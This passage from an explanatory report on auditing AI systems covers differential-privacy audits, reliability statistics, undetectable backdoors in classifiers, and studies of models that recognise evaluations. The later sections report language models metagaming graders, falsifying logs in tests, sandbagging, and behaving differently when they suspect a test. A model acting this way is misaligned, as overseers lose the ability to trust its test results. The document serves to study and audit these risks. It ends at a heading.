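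The number of changes grew 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes. The share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. Given the growth in volume, this implies that the number of changes without any human review rose roughly ninefold. Automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84% of changes.

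The share of changes that reversed earlier ones stayed about the same. This is some evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but He and colleagues warn that this measure misses defects, incidents and hard-to-maintain code. For example, a missing approval check could go unnoticed until the agent deletes something important. The study also covers only one company, which was unusually keen on AI.

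*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that people reviewed about 80% of the changes without traces of AI use in the open-source AI projects it examined. The rate for changes with such traces was typically 8 percentage points lower, though weighting the figures by contributor removes this gap. For contributors that the paper calls "fleet operators", the rate fell from about 50% to below 30%. Adding AI reviewers may not make it easier for human reviewers to keep up. In a survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers who used AI review reported about as much difficulty keeping up as those who didn't.

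The auditor should therefore be careful with a record of a colleague approving the code around `send`. At the company that He and colleagues studied, about half of all changes had human approval but no written comments. Some of those reviewers may have read every line, but she can't tell from the record which ones did. The code is only ten lines long, so she can read it herself.

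## Which properties cannot be judged from one run at a time?

Under requirement 6, the coding agent's answers to one customer must not depend on another customer's private record. The auditor's log might show that the agent opened Ben's record while working for Ana. But the log can't show whether the record affected its answer to her, because that depends on what the agent would have answered if the record had been different.

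Suppose Ana asks an agent which version of a payment library to install. The agent searches a folder of notes on past jobs, which includes a record that Ben uses version 4, and answers "version 4". An agent that copies Ben's choice would produce this log, but so would an agent that always recommends the newest release, if that is version 4.

| | Answer if Ben's record says 4 | Answer if Ben's record says 3 | Requirement 6 |
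|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that copies Ben | "version 4" | "version 3" | violated |
| Agent that picks the newest release | "version 4" | "version 4" | not violated by this pair |

If Ben's record is 4, the two agents' logs are identical, so a monitor that reads only the log must give both agents the same verdict. Recording more events wouldn't help the monitor tell them apart, because the run with the other record never took place.

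A single log can still be strong evidence of a violation. If Ben's record contains a random 20-character password and the agent's answer to Ana includes it, the agent almost certainly used the record, although it could in theory have produced the same characters without it.

### Hyperproperties and noninterference

Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, gave a general definition of requirements like this. Requirements 1 and 2 are trace properties, which a system $S$ meets when all its runs are in the set $P$ of acceptable runs. A hyperproperty $H$ is a set of acceptable sets of runs, and the system meets it when

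$$\mathrm{Runs}(S) \in H$$

Whether a run is acceptable can depend on the system's other runs. For example, a rule may require the mean response time over all runs to be below one second. A run with a five-second response may be acceptable if such runs are rare, so nobody can judge it without considering the others.

Requirement 6 is a form of noninterference, a rule from computer security under which the actions of users with access to secrets have no effect on what other users observe. Let $A(q, r)$ be the agent's answer to Ana's request $q$ when Ben's record is $r$ and everything else stays the same. If the agent is deterministic, the requirement is

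$$\forall q, r, r':\;\; A(q, r) = A(q, r')$$

This is the kind of guarantee that the designers of FIDES decided against. It forbids any effect on the answer, however indirect.

Two finite runs are enough to refute this version of requirement 6. Clarkson and Schneider use the term "$k$-safety" for hyperproperties whose violations can always be shown with at most $k$ finite runs. An ordinary safety property has $k = 1$, and requirement 6 has $k = 2$. In their example with a larger $k$, a system splits a secret into $k$ shares and must never output all of them across its runs. Each run could output only one share, so it could take all $k$ runs to show a violation.

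They prove that treating $k$ copies of the system as one larger system turns a $k$-safety property into an ordinary safety property. For requirement 6, the larger system is two copies of the agent that receive the same request but different versions of Ben's record. The rule "the two answers never differ" is then a safety property of the pair, so the usual proof methods for safety properties apply.

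A tester can use the same idea if she has a copy of the agent she can reset. She asks Ana's question, resets the agent, changes Ben's record and asks again. If the agent is deterministic, a different answer shows that it violates the requirement. If the answers match, she has checked only one request and one pair of records. The auditor can't run this test because she has only the logs.

### A stricter rule that a log can check

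Schneider notes that monitors said to prevent information flow actually enforce a stricter rule. For requirement 6, this rule could be "the agent never opens another customer's record while working for Ana", which the auditor can check from her log.

This rule stops the harmless agent that recommends the newest release, because that agent also searched the folder. It also covers only direct access, and the agent may have learned Ben's choice indirectly, from a summary of past jobs it wrote last week or from training on customer records.

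A monitor that halts a system removes some of its runs, which never breaks a trace property but can break a hyperproperty. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that can choose to output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. Its possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever the secret is, so it meets the rule that the possible outputs don't depend on the secret. If every run is removed except those in which it chooses to output the secret bit, the remaining system breaks the rule, although it does nothing that the original couldn't do.

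The example also shows that a rule about possible outputs is weak. A system that outputs the secret bit 98% of the time, and 0 or 1 otherwise, would still meet it. A language model usually picks its words at random from a probability distribution, so the rule has to compare probabilities:

$$\forall q, r, r', O:\;\; \Pr[A(q, r) \in O] = \Pr[A(q, r') \in O]$$

where $O$ is any set of answers. Two runs can no longer refute the requirement, because the agent might answer the same question differently even with the same record. The tester now has to repeat each run many times and compare frequencies.

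### Other requirements with the same form

Several well-known requirements on learned systems also compare runs that differ in one respect.

| Property | What differs between the runs | What must stay the same, or nearly so |
|---|---|---|
| Noninterference | another customer's record | the answer |
| Robustness | a few characters of a command | the label |
| Individual fairness | minor details of two applicants | the decision |
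| Differential privacy | one person's data in the training set | the probability of each possible trained model |

A proof of local robustness fixes one input in advance, so its label is known and each nearby input can be judged against that label. If requirement 4 covers all commands, it is a rule about pairs of commands, and no useful classifier can meet it. For example, `ls` lists files and `rm` deletes them, but changing one character at a time turns `ls` into `rs` and then `rm`. If a one-character change never alters the label, `ls` and `rm` must have the same label, as must any two commands of equal length.

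The requirement therefore needs a narrower definition of "slightly" or a narrower set of commands. In *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness*, Gupta, Henzinger and colleagues (2025) restrict the requirement to the commands, or other inputs, that occur in use. They argue that a classifier with a flaw near some boundary may be acceptable as long as no inputs near that boundary turn up.

### Comparing stored runs

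Gupta and colleagues use one definition for robustness and individual fairness. A classifier $D$ treats two inputs $x$ and $x'$ consistently if

$$d_X(x, x') \le \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; d_Z(D(x), D(x')) \le \delta$$

where $d_X$ measures the distance between inputs, $d_Z$ measures the distance between outputs, and $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are limits that somebody has to choose. A log passes if every pair of its entries satisfies this condition.

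Their monitor stores every input with its output. When a new input arrives, the monitor searches the store for earlier inputs within distance $\varepsilon$ and reports any whose output differs too much. If the command-risk classifier labels `rm -r build` risky in March and `rm -r builds` harmless in June, the monitor reports the March command as soon as the June label appears. A person can then decide which label was wrong. The auditor could run the same search over last year's log if the log includes the labels.

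The search gets slower as the store grows. Comparing each new input with all the earlier ones takes about 500 billion comparisons for a million inputs. The tool Clemont can instead index the older inputs and compare the new input directly only with those that arrived since the index was last rebuilt. Under one common measure of distance, two inputs are close only if they are close in every coordinate, so Clemont can divide the coordinates among several processors and keep only the earlier inputs that all of them report as close.

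The tests used three image datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet) and three datasets about people (German, Adult and COMPAS). For some image tests, a separate model converted each picture into a list of numbers, so that pictures with similar content counted as close even when their pixels differed. The monitors took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds per decision on large models. A laptop with 8 GB of memory was enough for every benchmark except the ImageNet robustness test, where each picture has about 150,000 numbers and the researchers used machines with 256 GB. The direct comparison was the fastest method on these benchmarks because the datasets were small. Another speed test used 10.5 million entries with made-up outputs.

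The size of the monitored model does not affect the search, because the monitor needs only inputs and outputs. Some of the models had more than 350 million parameters, far too many for existing tools to prove them robust for all inputs. Storage may be a bigger obstacle for the company, because a monitor for individual fairness has to keep every decision, including the personal details behind it. A monitor for group fairness, which compares the average treatment of groups, can keep a few statistics and discard the individual decisions.

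Gupta and colleagues found violations in all but a few of the fairness tests. Training for robustness or fairness reduced the violations, but many remained. The measured rates don't predict how often violations would occur in ordinary use, because the researchers deliberately altered some of the images. In most tests on blurred or otherwise degraded images, heavier degradation led to fewer violations. The researchers suspect that the degraded images no longer counted as similar to the originals, so a different label was no longer a violation. A low violation rate may therefore reflect the choice of distance more than the quality of the classifier.

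Every reported violation is real under the chosen distances and limits, and it proves that the classifier isn't robust for all inputs. A log without violations doesn't prove that the classifier is robust, because a classifier that gives different labels to two similar inputs that aren't in the log could have produced the same log.

This kind of search is less useful for requirement 6, because the log would have to contain the same request from Ana twice, with only Ben's record changed in between.

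### How differential privacy limits the effect of one record

If the company trains its model on customer records, Ben's record can affect Ana's answers through the weights, without the agent opening any file. Differential privacy limits how much one person's data can affect the result of a computation. A randomised algorithm $A$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record, and every set $O$ of possible results,

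$$\Pr[A(D) \in O] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[A(D') \in O] + \delta$$

The result might be a published statistic or a trained model. With a small $\varepsilon$, each result is almost equally likely with and without Ben's record. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the two probabilities differ by at most about 10%, and at $\varepsilon = 8$ one can be nearly 3,000 times the other. The term $\delta$, usually tiny, allows for rare exceptions.

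If $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are both zero, the probabilities are equal, as in the version of requirement 6 for random answers. Training would then be useless, for the same reason that `ls` and `rm` ended up with one label. We can turn any dataset into any other of the same size by replacing one record at a time, so the trained model couldn't depend on the data. Differential privacy avoids this by letting small differences add up. With $\delta = 0$, the probabilities for datasets that differ in $k$ records can differ by a factor of up to $e^{k\varepsilon}$.

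A count gives the simplest example of a proof. Suppose the company publishes how many customers use version 4, after adding random noise $z$ with a probability density proportional to $e^{-\varepsilon |z|}$. Let $c$ be the true count with Ben's record and $c'$ the count without it, so $|c - c'| \le 1$. For any published number $y$, the ratio of the two densities is

$$\frac{e^{-\varepsilon |y - c|}}{e^{-\varepsilon |y - c'|}} \;=\; e^{\varepsilon (|y - c'| - |y - c|)} \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon |c - c'|} \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}$$

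The proof covers every dataset and every published number, so it covers any attack that uses the number. It relies on a limit on how much one person can change the count, called the sensitivity, and on noise that matches it. If one person could change the count by 4 and the company didn't increase the noise, the true guarantee would be $4\varepsilon$.

The standard method for neural networks, DP-SGD, applies this idea at every training step. For each example in a batch, it computes a gradient, which is a list of numbers describing how the example would change the weights. It shrinks, or "clips", any gradient longer than a limit $C$, sums the gradients, and adds noise in proportion to $C$ before updating the weights. A separate calculation combines the privacy loss of all the steps into an overall $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$.

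### Refuting a claimed ε with an attack

An attacker who has the trained model can try to guess whether Ben's record was in the training data. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of models trained with the record for which the attacker guesses "yes", and the false positive rate (FPR) is the corresponding share of models trained without it. Taking $O$ in the definition to be all the models for which the attacker says "yes" gives

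$$\mathrm{TPR} \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\, \mathrm{FPR} + \delta \qquad\text{and so}\qquad \varepsilon \;\ge\; \ln \frac{\mathrm{TPR} - \delta}{\mathrm{FPR}}$$

Suppose an attack has a TPR of 50% and an FPR of 1%, and $\delta$ is 0. Then $\varepsilon$ is at least $\ln 50$, or about 3.9. The attack would refute a claim by the company that $\varepsilon$ is 1, because the TPR could then be at most 2.7% at an FPR of 1%.

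The attacker can only estimate these rates from a limited number of models. An attack with one correct "yes" and no false ones has an estimated FPR of zero, so the formula gives an infinite $\varepsilon$, but a few more trials could change the result completely. Auditors therefore use a lower confidence limit for the TPR and an upper one for the FPR in the formula.

A failed attack does not show that an algorithm is private. If the attacker guesses at random, both rates are 0.5 and the formula gives $\varepsilon \ge 0$, which is true of every algorithm. The definition covers every record, dataset and attack, and a better attack or a more unusual record might have succeeded.

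### An audit that found a bug

*Debugging Differential Privacy* (Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues, 2022) audited the public code of Backpropagation Clipping, a training method. Its developers reported 98.9% accuracy on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with an $\varepsilon$ of 0.21 and a $\delta$ of $10^{-5}$, a result about 30 times better than the state of the art.

The auditors took a digit from the test images, gave it a wrong label and added a checkerboard pattern in one corner to make it more distinctive. They trained 100,000 models on the ordinary 60,000 training images and another 100,000 on the same images plus the altered one. For each model, they computed the loss on the altered image, a number that is low when the model predicts the given label well. They guessed that a model had been trained on the altered image if its loss was below 2.64.

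| | Models | Guessed "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with the altered image | 100,000 | 4,922 |
| Trained without it | 100,000 | 174 |

The attack missed 95% of the models trained with the image, so it was weak by ordinary standards. But if $\varepsilon$ had been 0.21, an attack with a false positive rate of 174 in 100,000 could have made only about 216 correct guesses. After allowing for chance, Tramèr and colleagues concluded that $\varepsilon$ was above 2.79, with an error probability below one in ten billion. They estimate that 1,000 models would have been enough to reject the claim with 99% confidence, which would take about eight hours on one graphics processor.

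The attack showed that something was wrong, but the auditors had to examine the implementation to find the cause. The code computed the average loss over a batch, which divided each example's gradient by the batch size. It clipped these gradients, then divided by the batch size again when it calculated the sensitivity.

For example, with a batch of 4 and a clipping limit of 1, the code assumed that one example could change the result by at most 1/4, but it could change the result by 1, so the noise was four times too small. The real batches had 4,096 images, so the noise was 4,096 times too small. The developers accepted the finding and set out to increase the noise, though Tramèr and colleagues report that this significantly reduces the model's accuracy.

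### Recent audits

Training 200,000 models is impractical when one model takes weeks. *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (2023) introduced a design that trains only one. The auditor prepares many test records, randomly includes each one in the training data or leaves it out, and trains the model. She then guesses which records the model was trained on. Each record provides one guess, so a single run can supply thousands.

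*Let's Ask Gauss* (2026) improves the statistics of this design. For DP-SGD, its lower bounds reach 63% to 84% of the theoretical $\varepsilon$, at 95% confidence, for an auditor who can also observe the training process. In one test, the researchers introduced a bug by scaling the noise for half the clipping limit used in training, which raised the true $\varepsilon$ from 8 to about 22. The 2023 method missed the bug because its lower bound of 5.5 was consistent with the claimed 8. The new method detected it with a lower bound of 15.8, which is above the claimed value.

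Some published bounds are too high because of how the auditors chose the attack's threshold. Tramèr and colleagues chose theirs on one set of models, discarded those models and trained new ones for the audit. An auditor who instead tries many thresholds on the same scores and reports the best one is partly selecting for luck. With 20 independent attempts, each with a 5% chance of overstating $\varepsilon$, the chance of at least one overstatement is 64%. (Thresholds applied to the same scores aren't independent, so the real figure is lower, but it can still be well above 5%.)

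*Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias* (2026) found this mistake in two recent audits in which the attacker has only the final model. The best valid method gave a lower bound that was 74% smaller when the theoretical $\varepsilon$ was 1 and 12% smaller when it was 10. The correction therefore matters most for systems with strong privacy claims.

Even a valid audit usually leaves a gap between its lower bound and the proved upper bound. A stronger attack might close the gap, or the proof might be too pessimistic. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) points out that standard proofs assume the attacker can see every intermediate model during training. A company that releases only the final model may therefore provide more privacy than its proof guarantees, but failed attacks can't establish that it does.

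### What proof and code review add

A proof covers attacks that nobody has thought of, but it applies to the algorithm as written in the paper. The developers of Backpropagation Clipping had a proof, and their code ran something else. Someone has to compare the two, and the points to check are fairly specific:

- whether the code clips each person's contribution before it combines them, and whether it averages before or after clipping;
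- whether the noise matches the largest change that one person can cause in that code;
- whether the batch size and number of steps in the privacy calculation are those of the actual training run;
- whether customer data affects the model by any route that bypasses the noise, such as a choice of settings based on the same records.

A run-time test can help with some of this. If one example can change a batch's gradient by at most $s$, as claimed, the gradient for a batch of $B$ examples can't be longer than $B \cdot s$. Tramèr and colleagues recommend checking this, and the faulty code fails the test. Passing the test doesn't prove that $s$ is right, because the gradients in one batch may be much shorter than the longest possible ones.

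An audit remains useful after a proof and a review, because it tests the code that ran and doesn't rely on the reviewer's understanding of it. *Debugging Differential Privacy* mentions two earlier implementations with very similar mistakes, so experts do miss such mistakes. If the audit's lower bound is 6.7 and the proved upper bound is 8, and both the review and the statistics are sound, the company knows the true value lies between those bounds.

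### Hiding the secret from the program

Sometimes a company can meet a requirement about pairs of runs without comparing any runs. Hamlen and colleagues describe a folder containing a secret file whose existence must stay hidden from untrusted programs, which are allowed to list the folder's contents. A program obeys the policy if it behaves exactly as it would if the secret file weren't there.

No monitor can enforce this policy exactly. To decide whether a program violates it, the monitor would have to compare the program's behaviour with and without the file. Hamlen and colleagues show that this comparison is as hard as deciding whether two arbitrary programs always behave alike. That puts the policy outside the co-recursively enumerable class, which contains every policy that monitors can enforce. A monitor could block all requests for the list, but this would also stop programs that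 read the list and ignore the secret file.

The solution is to rewrite the program before it runs, so that every request for the list returns one without the secret file. A program that would have ignored the file behaves as before. A program that would have reacted to it no longer can. The rewriter never has to work out which kind of program it has, and this is why it succeeds where a monitor fails. (Rewriting has limits too. Hamlen and colleagues prove that no rewriter can enforce the rule that a program must halt on at least one input.)

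The company can treat requirement 6 the same way, by filtering every search of the notes folder so that, while the agent works for Ana, it returns only her own records and material that contains no customer data. The agent that copied Ben's choice can no longer do so, and the agent that recommends the newest release gives the same answer as before. A reviewer then has to check that the filter covers every route to the records, including old summaries, caches, error messages and the model's training data. If the code counts search results before filtering them, even the count could reveal that Ben has a record.

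Filtering doesn't work if the agent's task needs the hidden data. Suppose the company wants the agent to recommend the version that most customers use. Ben is one of those customers, so the recommendation has to take his record into account. The company could give the agent a noisy count for each version instead of the records. Ana's answer could still depend on Ben's record, but only within the limit set by $\varepsilon$. The company would have to reword requirement 6 to permit that.

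## What does a record without failures leave open?

Requirement 7 is that the coding agent fails less than once in a million tasks and has no hidden trigger. Suppose the auditor's log covers 400,000 tasks and she finds no failures. She can work out an upper limit on the failure rate, but it is too high to support the company's claim. The log is much less useful for ruling out a hidden trigger, because it contains only inputs that somebody tried.

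### How many clean tasks support a claim

Let $p$ be the probability that the agent fails on a task. If $p$ is the same for every task and the tasks are independent, the chance of $n$ tasks without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. A large $p$ makes a clean record unlikely, so the usual method rejects every $p$ that would give the record a chance below 5%. The largest $p$ that survives satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \qquad\text{and so}\qquad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

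because $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small.

For 400,000 clean tasks, the upper limit on the failure rate is 7.5 per million. To lower it to one per million, the auditor needs about three million clean tasks, or seven and a half years of logs like this one. A single failure would raise the number of tasks needed to about 4.7 million.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) explains that a classical 95% statement of this kind measures how severely the test would have challenged an unreliable system. People often misread the 95% as the probability that the failure rate is below the limit. Calculating that probability requires a Bayesian method, which starts from a prior. The prior describes how likely each failure rate is judged to be before the test.

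It could take far fewer tasks to refute the claim than to support it. If the agent's failure rate is exactly one in a million tasks, 400,000 tasks will produce 0.4 failures on average, and the chance of three or more is less than 1%. Three failures in that many tasks would therefore be good grounds for rejecting the claim.

### One failure in a billion hours

The same formula works for hours of operation. To support a failure rate below one in a billion hours, a system has to run for three billion hours, or about 340,000 years, without failing. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, report that civil aviation sets this limit on the rate of catastrophic failures. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that just meets the limit still has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, so the limit isn't excessive.

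In 1993, Butler and Finelli calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* how long a tester would wait for the first failure of a system that fails on one ten-hour flight in a billion. The wait would average over a million years when testing one copy of the system, and 114 years when testing 10,000 copies at once.

Testing faster than real time shortens the wait for a system that rarely has anything to do. If the system receives one input a month and a test takes a tenth of a second, the expected wait falls to 16 days. But a flight-control system receives ten or more inputs a second, so there is no idle time to skip. The tester also has to determine whether each answer was right, which often takes longer than producing it. The same is true of the coding agent. The company can run many tasks in parallel, but somebody has to judge the results.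 If the judge recognises only half of all failures, the company needs six million tasks instead of three million.

Another approach is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement in reliability. When Butler and Finelli did this for six programs, the predicted wait for the last bug that had to be fixed ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. Bugs that cause frequent failures appear before those that rarely cause any, so reliability improves more slowly as testing continues. In one project that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, the average time between failures grew 3.6-fold while the total testing time grew nearly twelvefold.

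A company could also run two agents on every task and compare their answers. As with two mechanisms inside one model, their failure rates multiply only if the failures are independent, and they aren't independent when some tasks are harder for both agents. Suppose 1% of tasks are hard, each agent fails on a tenth of those, and neither fails on the rest. Each agent then fails once in 1,000 tasks, but both fail together once in 10,000 instead of once in a million. Littlewood and Strigini cite experiments with separately written programs in which reliability improved, but by much less than independence would imply.

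At least some standards writers accepted these arguments. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, recommends statistical testing but states that it can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. One failure in a million tasks is a much less demanding target. A popular agent might complete three million tasks in a week, and at that volume the assumptions behind the formula matter more than the number of tasks.

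### When tasks repeat or the mix changes

Suppose most of the three million tasks are repeats, such as a formatting job that a customer's agent runs every night. If the log contains only 10,000 distinct tasks, and the agent handles each one the same way every time, the log counts as 10,000 trials. The upper limit on the failure rate is then 3 in 10,000, which is 300 times the rate the company claims.

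Failures may also come in clusters, for example because a server is down. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, use a model with a separate probability $\lambda$ that a run fails if the previous run failed. A cluster then lasts $1/(1-\lambda)$ runs on average, so the same overall failure rate $p$ produces fewer clusters, and a clean record becomes easier to obtain by luck. The number of clean runs needed is roughly

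$$n \approx \frac{3}{p\,(1-\lambda)}$$

With $\lambda = 0.9$, failures come in groups of ten on average, and the company needs 30 million clean tasks instead of three million.

The formula also assumes that next year's tasks will resemble last year's. Suppose one task in 1,000 involves moving a database, so a record of three million tasks without a failure includes 3,000 database moves. The upper limit on the failure rate for those moves alone is 3/3,000, or one in 1,000. If they grow to a tenth of all tasks next year, the record no longer rules out an overall rate of one failure in 10,000. Littlewood and Strigini note that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knew how to predict one site's experience from another's.

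Strictly, the failure-free count restarts at zero with each new version of the agent, because a fix can introduce a worse fault than the one it removes. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes methods that carry evidence over from an older version on the assumption that the change was an improvement, which would need separate evidence for a retrained language model.

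### Triggers that no amount of testing finds

An attacker who knows a hidden trigger can type it into the next task, even if it has never occurred in three million tasks. The attacker chooses the task deliberately rather than picking it at random from last year's mix.

Researchers call such a trigger and the behaviour it switches on a backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) opens with the example of a bank that pays an outside firm to train a classifier to approve or reject loans. The bank checks the classifier on held-out cases and finds it accurate. But the firm has kept a secret key, and with it can get any application approved by making a tiny change, such as altering the last digits of the loan amount. The firm could sell this service to applicants.

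The paper's main theorem says that a dishonest trainer can add such a backdoor to the result of any training procedure, and that nobody without the key can detect it by submitting inputs and reading the answers. Let $h$ be the honest classifier, $\tilde h$ the one with the backdoor, and $D$ any efficient testing procedure that ends by accepting or rejecting. Then

$$\Big|\Pr\big[D \text{ accepts } h\big] - \Pr\big[D \text{ accepts } \tilde h\big]\Big| \;\le\; \text{a negligible amount}$$

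"Efficient" means the running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the length of the key, and "negligible" means the difference shrinks faster than one over any polynomial in that length. With a long enough key, a billion well-chosen tests are hardly better than none. Even someone who has seen examples of altered applications can't produce new ones.

The theorem assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that a computer can evaluate quickly but can't efficiently reverse. Nobody has proved that they exist, but most of modern cryptography depends on them. If they don't exist, the theorem might not apply to an auditor's case, but secure digital signatures would also be impossible.

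The theorem shows that a clean test record can't rule out a backdoor, not that any particular model has one. This limit matters most when the company didn't train the model itself. If it downloaded the command-risk classifier, for example, no amount of testing would show that the supplier hadn't added a backdoor.

### When the inspector has the weights

The general theorem doesn't guarantee that the backdoor is hidden from an inspector who has the weights. She might notice something odd in the network, but without the key she couldn't efficiently find an input that triggers the backdoor.

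Goldwasser and colleagues also prove a stronger result for a much narrower class of networks. These have one hidden layer, whose weights the trainer draws at random and then leaves fixed, so training changes only the output layer. For one such design, no efficient algorithm can distinguish an honest network from one with a backdoor, even given all the weights and the training data. The proof depends on the assumption that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve. Several newer encryption schemes depend on the same kind of assumption. A version for a one-layer ReLU network depends on a different one.

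It follows that access to the weights doesn't always help. The result even limits robustness proofs, because every input to the altered network has a close neighbour with the wrong label. A tool that could efficiently prove the honest networks robust would also tell the two kinds apart, so no such tool can exist if the assumption holds. (Branch and bound is still possible, because it may take exponential time.)

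But the theorem doesn't cover modern language models, because developers adjust every layer of them during training. The paper calls its result a proof of concept and leaves open whether a backdoor of this kind could survive ordinary training. An inspector who has the weights of the coding agent's language model has no method that is sure to find a backdoor, though nobody has shown that the search must fail.

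### What newer work can detect or remove

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that one common kind of backdoor can't have this protection. In a poisoning attack, the attacker adds labelled examples to the training data, and the model learns the trigger rule from those examples. A defender who has the weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can recover the rule by running the same training procedure. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker can't install it this way either. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters fit this account.

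The result helps more after an incident than before one, because the defender needs to have seen examples of triggers. It covers reconstructing a trigger rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists. It also excludes the backdoors in the 2022 theorems, which don't enter through labels.

Searching for an unknown trigger has had mixed results. *ToxScreen* (2026) tested several methods on language models with planted backdoors. One method ranked a list of candidate strings by how often each produced the bad behaviour, and it recovered the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well. Three methods that use gradients to construct a trigger never recovered it. They instead found general-purpose jailbreaks, which are inputs that get around a model's safeguards whether or not it has a backdoor. The ranking method presumably works only if the trigger is on the list and the tester knows which bad behaviour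 to look for.

*LLM Forensics* (2026) examined the internal features of models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switch from English to French or German after a trigger. Many features responded reliably to the trigger, so they made good detectors. Removing those features rarely stopped the switch, but removing features from the residual stream, the main channel carrying information between layers, could. The researchers already knew the trigger, which an auditor would not.

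Sometimes a defender can remove a backdoor without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) shows how to do this using known structure in the correct answers. Suppose, for example, that the correct answer $f$ is known to be a linear function, so that $f(x) = f(x + r) - f(r)$ for every $r$. To evaluate a suspicious input $x$, the defender picks a random $r$, runs the model on $x + r$ and on $r$, and subtracts the second output from the first. Each of these inputs is random on its own, so the model never receives the one the attacker chose. The defender doesn't need the model's weights, but she does need the structure, and there is no comparable formula for whether a command is risky.

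The 2022 paper suggests a cruder defence, adding different random noise to several copies of the input and averaging the classifier's answers. This neutralises triggers that are small compared with the noise. It does not stop an attacker who can make larger changes, and too much noise makes the classifier useless on ordinary inputs.

### When a model recognises the test

Even without a planted backdoor, a test can trigger different behaviour if the system detects that it is being tested, a problem that Dalrymple and colleagues raised.

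In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, measured how often OpenAI's model o3 mentioned in its chain of thought being in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend. On these evaluations, the share of answers with such a mention rose from 2% to 20.6% over part of o3's training, although this training included no alignment evaluations. The share stayed at zero on tests of ability. The researchers also tracked "metagaming", a broader category that covers any reasoning about graders or oversight outside the scenario.

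In a test that tempts the model to falsify a log, later training cut metagaming from 54.9% to 2.7% and misbehaviour from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI couldn't yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or only to leave its reasoning about graders unspoken. Metagaming and misbehaviour both rose in another test, which gives the model a reason to do badly on purpose. In real use, metagaming appeared in about 0.01% of conversations in a sample from OpenAI's internal coding traffic.

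Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) note in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* that developers of several leading models have recently reported that their models say less often that they recognise a test. The models could be recognising fewer tests, or just mentioning it less often. To help develop better detectors, the researchers trained a model to add a marker to its answer whenever it recognises a test, so that others can check the results of their detection methods against the marker.

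Signs that a model recognizes a test also appear in its internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that the activity of six open models could be used to predict, with better than chance accuracy, whether a prompt was a test. In the one model family whose training stages were public, the signal was present before the model had learned to act as an assistant. Recognition therefore doesn't depend on reward for passing tests, though such training may change what the model does with it.

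### The figures for Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which the company released only to selected partners, gives figures for both tests and real use. Anthropic removed the test conversations that openly mentioned evaluation, then used a tool that turns the model's internal activity into short text descriptions.

| | Turns with signs of test recognition |
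|---|---|
| Simulated audit conversations | 7.6%, mostly unspoken (another 9.4% were ambiguous) |
| Internal coding sessions | 7 of about 2,700, or 0.3%, all unspoken |

The tool's descriptions may be wrong, and a second detector agreed with them only weakly. Recognition also varied widely around the average, and was especially common in scenarios about shutdown, high-stakes autonomy and the discovery of wrongdoing. A clean record would be most valuable in those scenarios. Anthropic saw no obvious difference in the model's behaviour scores between them and the others.

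To find out whether recognition affects behaviour, the researchers suppressed the internal patterns associated with recognition in an early version of the model. Misbehaviour increased moderately, mainly because the model helped more often with misuse. Deception and power-seeking changed little, and the overall rate of misbehaviour was still below that of two earlier Claude models without suppression. The tests therefore seem to have been somewhat too favourable to this model, but not completely misleading.

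A model could also misbehave so rarely that tests are unlikely to include a case. Anthropic asked the model to take a harmless action in 1% of 4,000 attempts, which should have produced about 40 cases. The model never took the action unless the prompt helped it choose at random, and even then it did so at most 18 times. This is somewhat reassuring about this model, but a model that could limit its misbehavior to one in a million attempts would pass nearly any laboratory test.

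Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tested more directly why a model behaves well. They trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. One set said that graders reward finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other said the reverse. If a model is honest regardless of what graders reward, the two copies should be about equally honest. The difference in honesty was small for an early training version of o3 and large for a late one. The late version might therefore score high on honesty only because it expects the grader to reward honesty.

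### The auditing games

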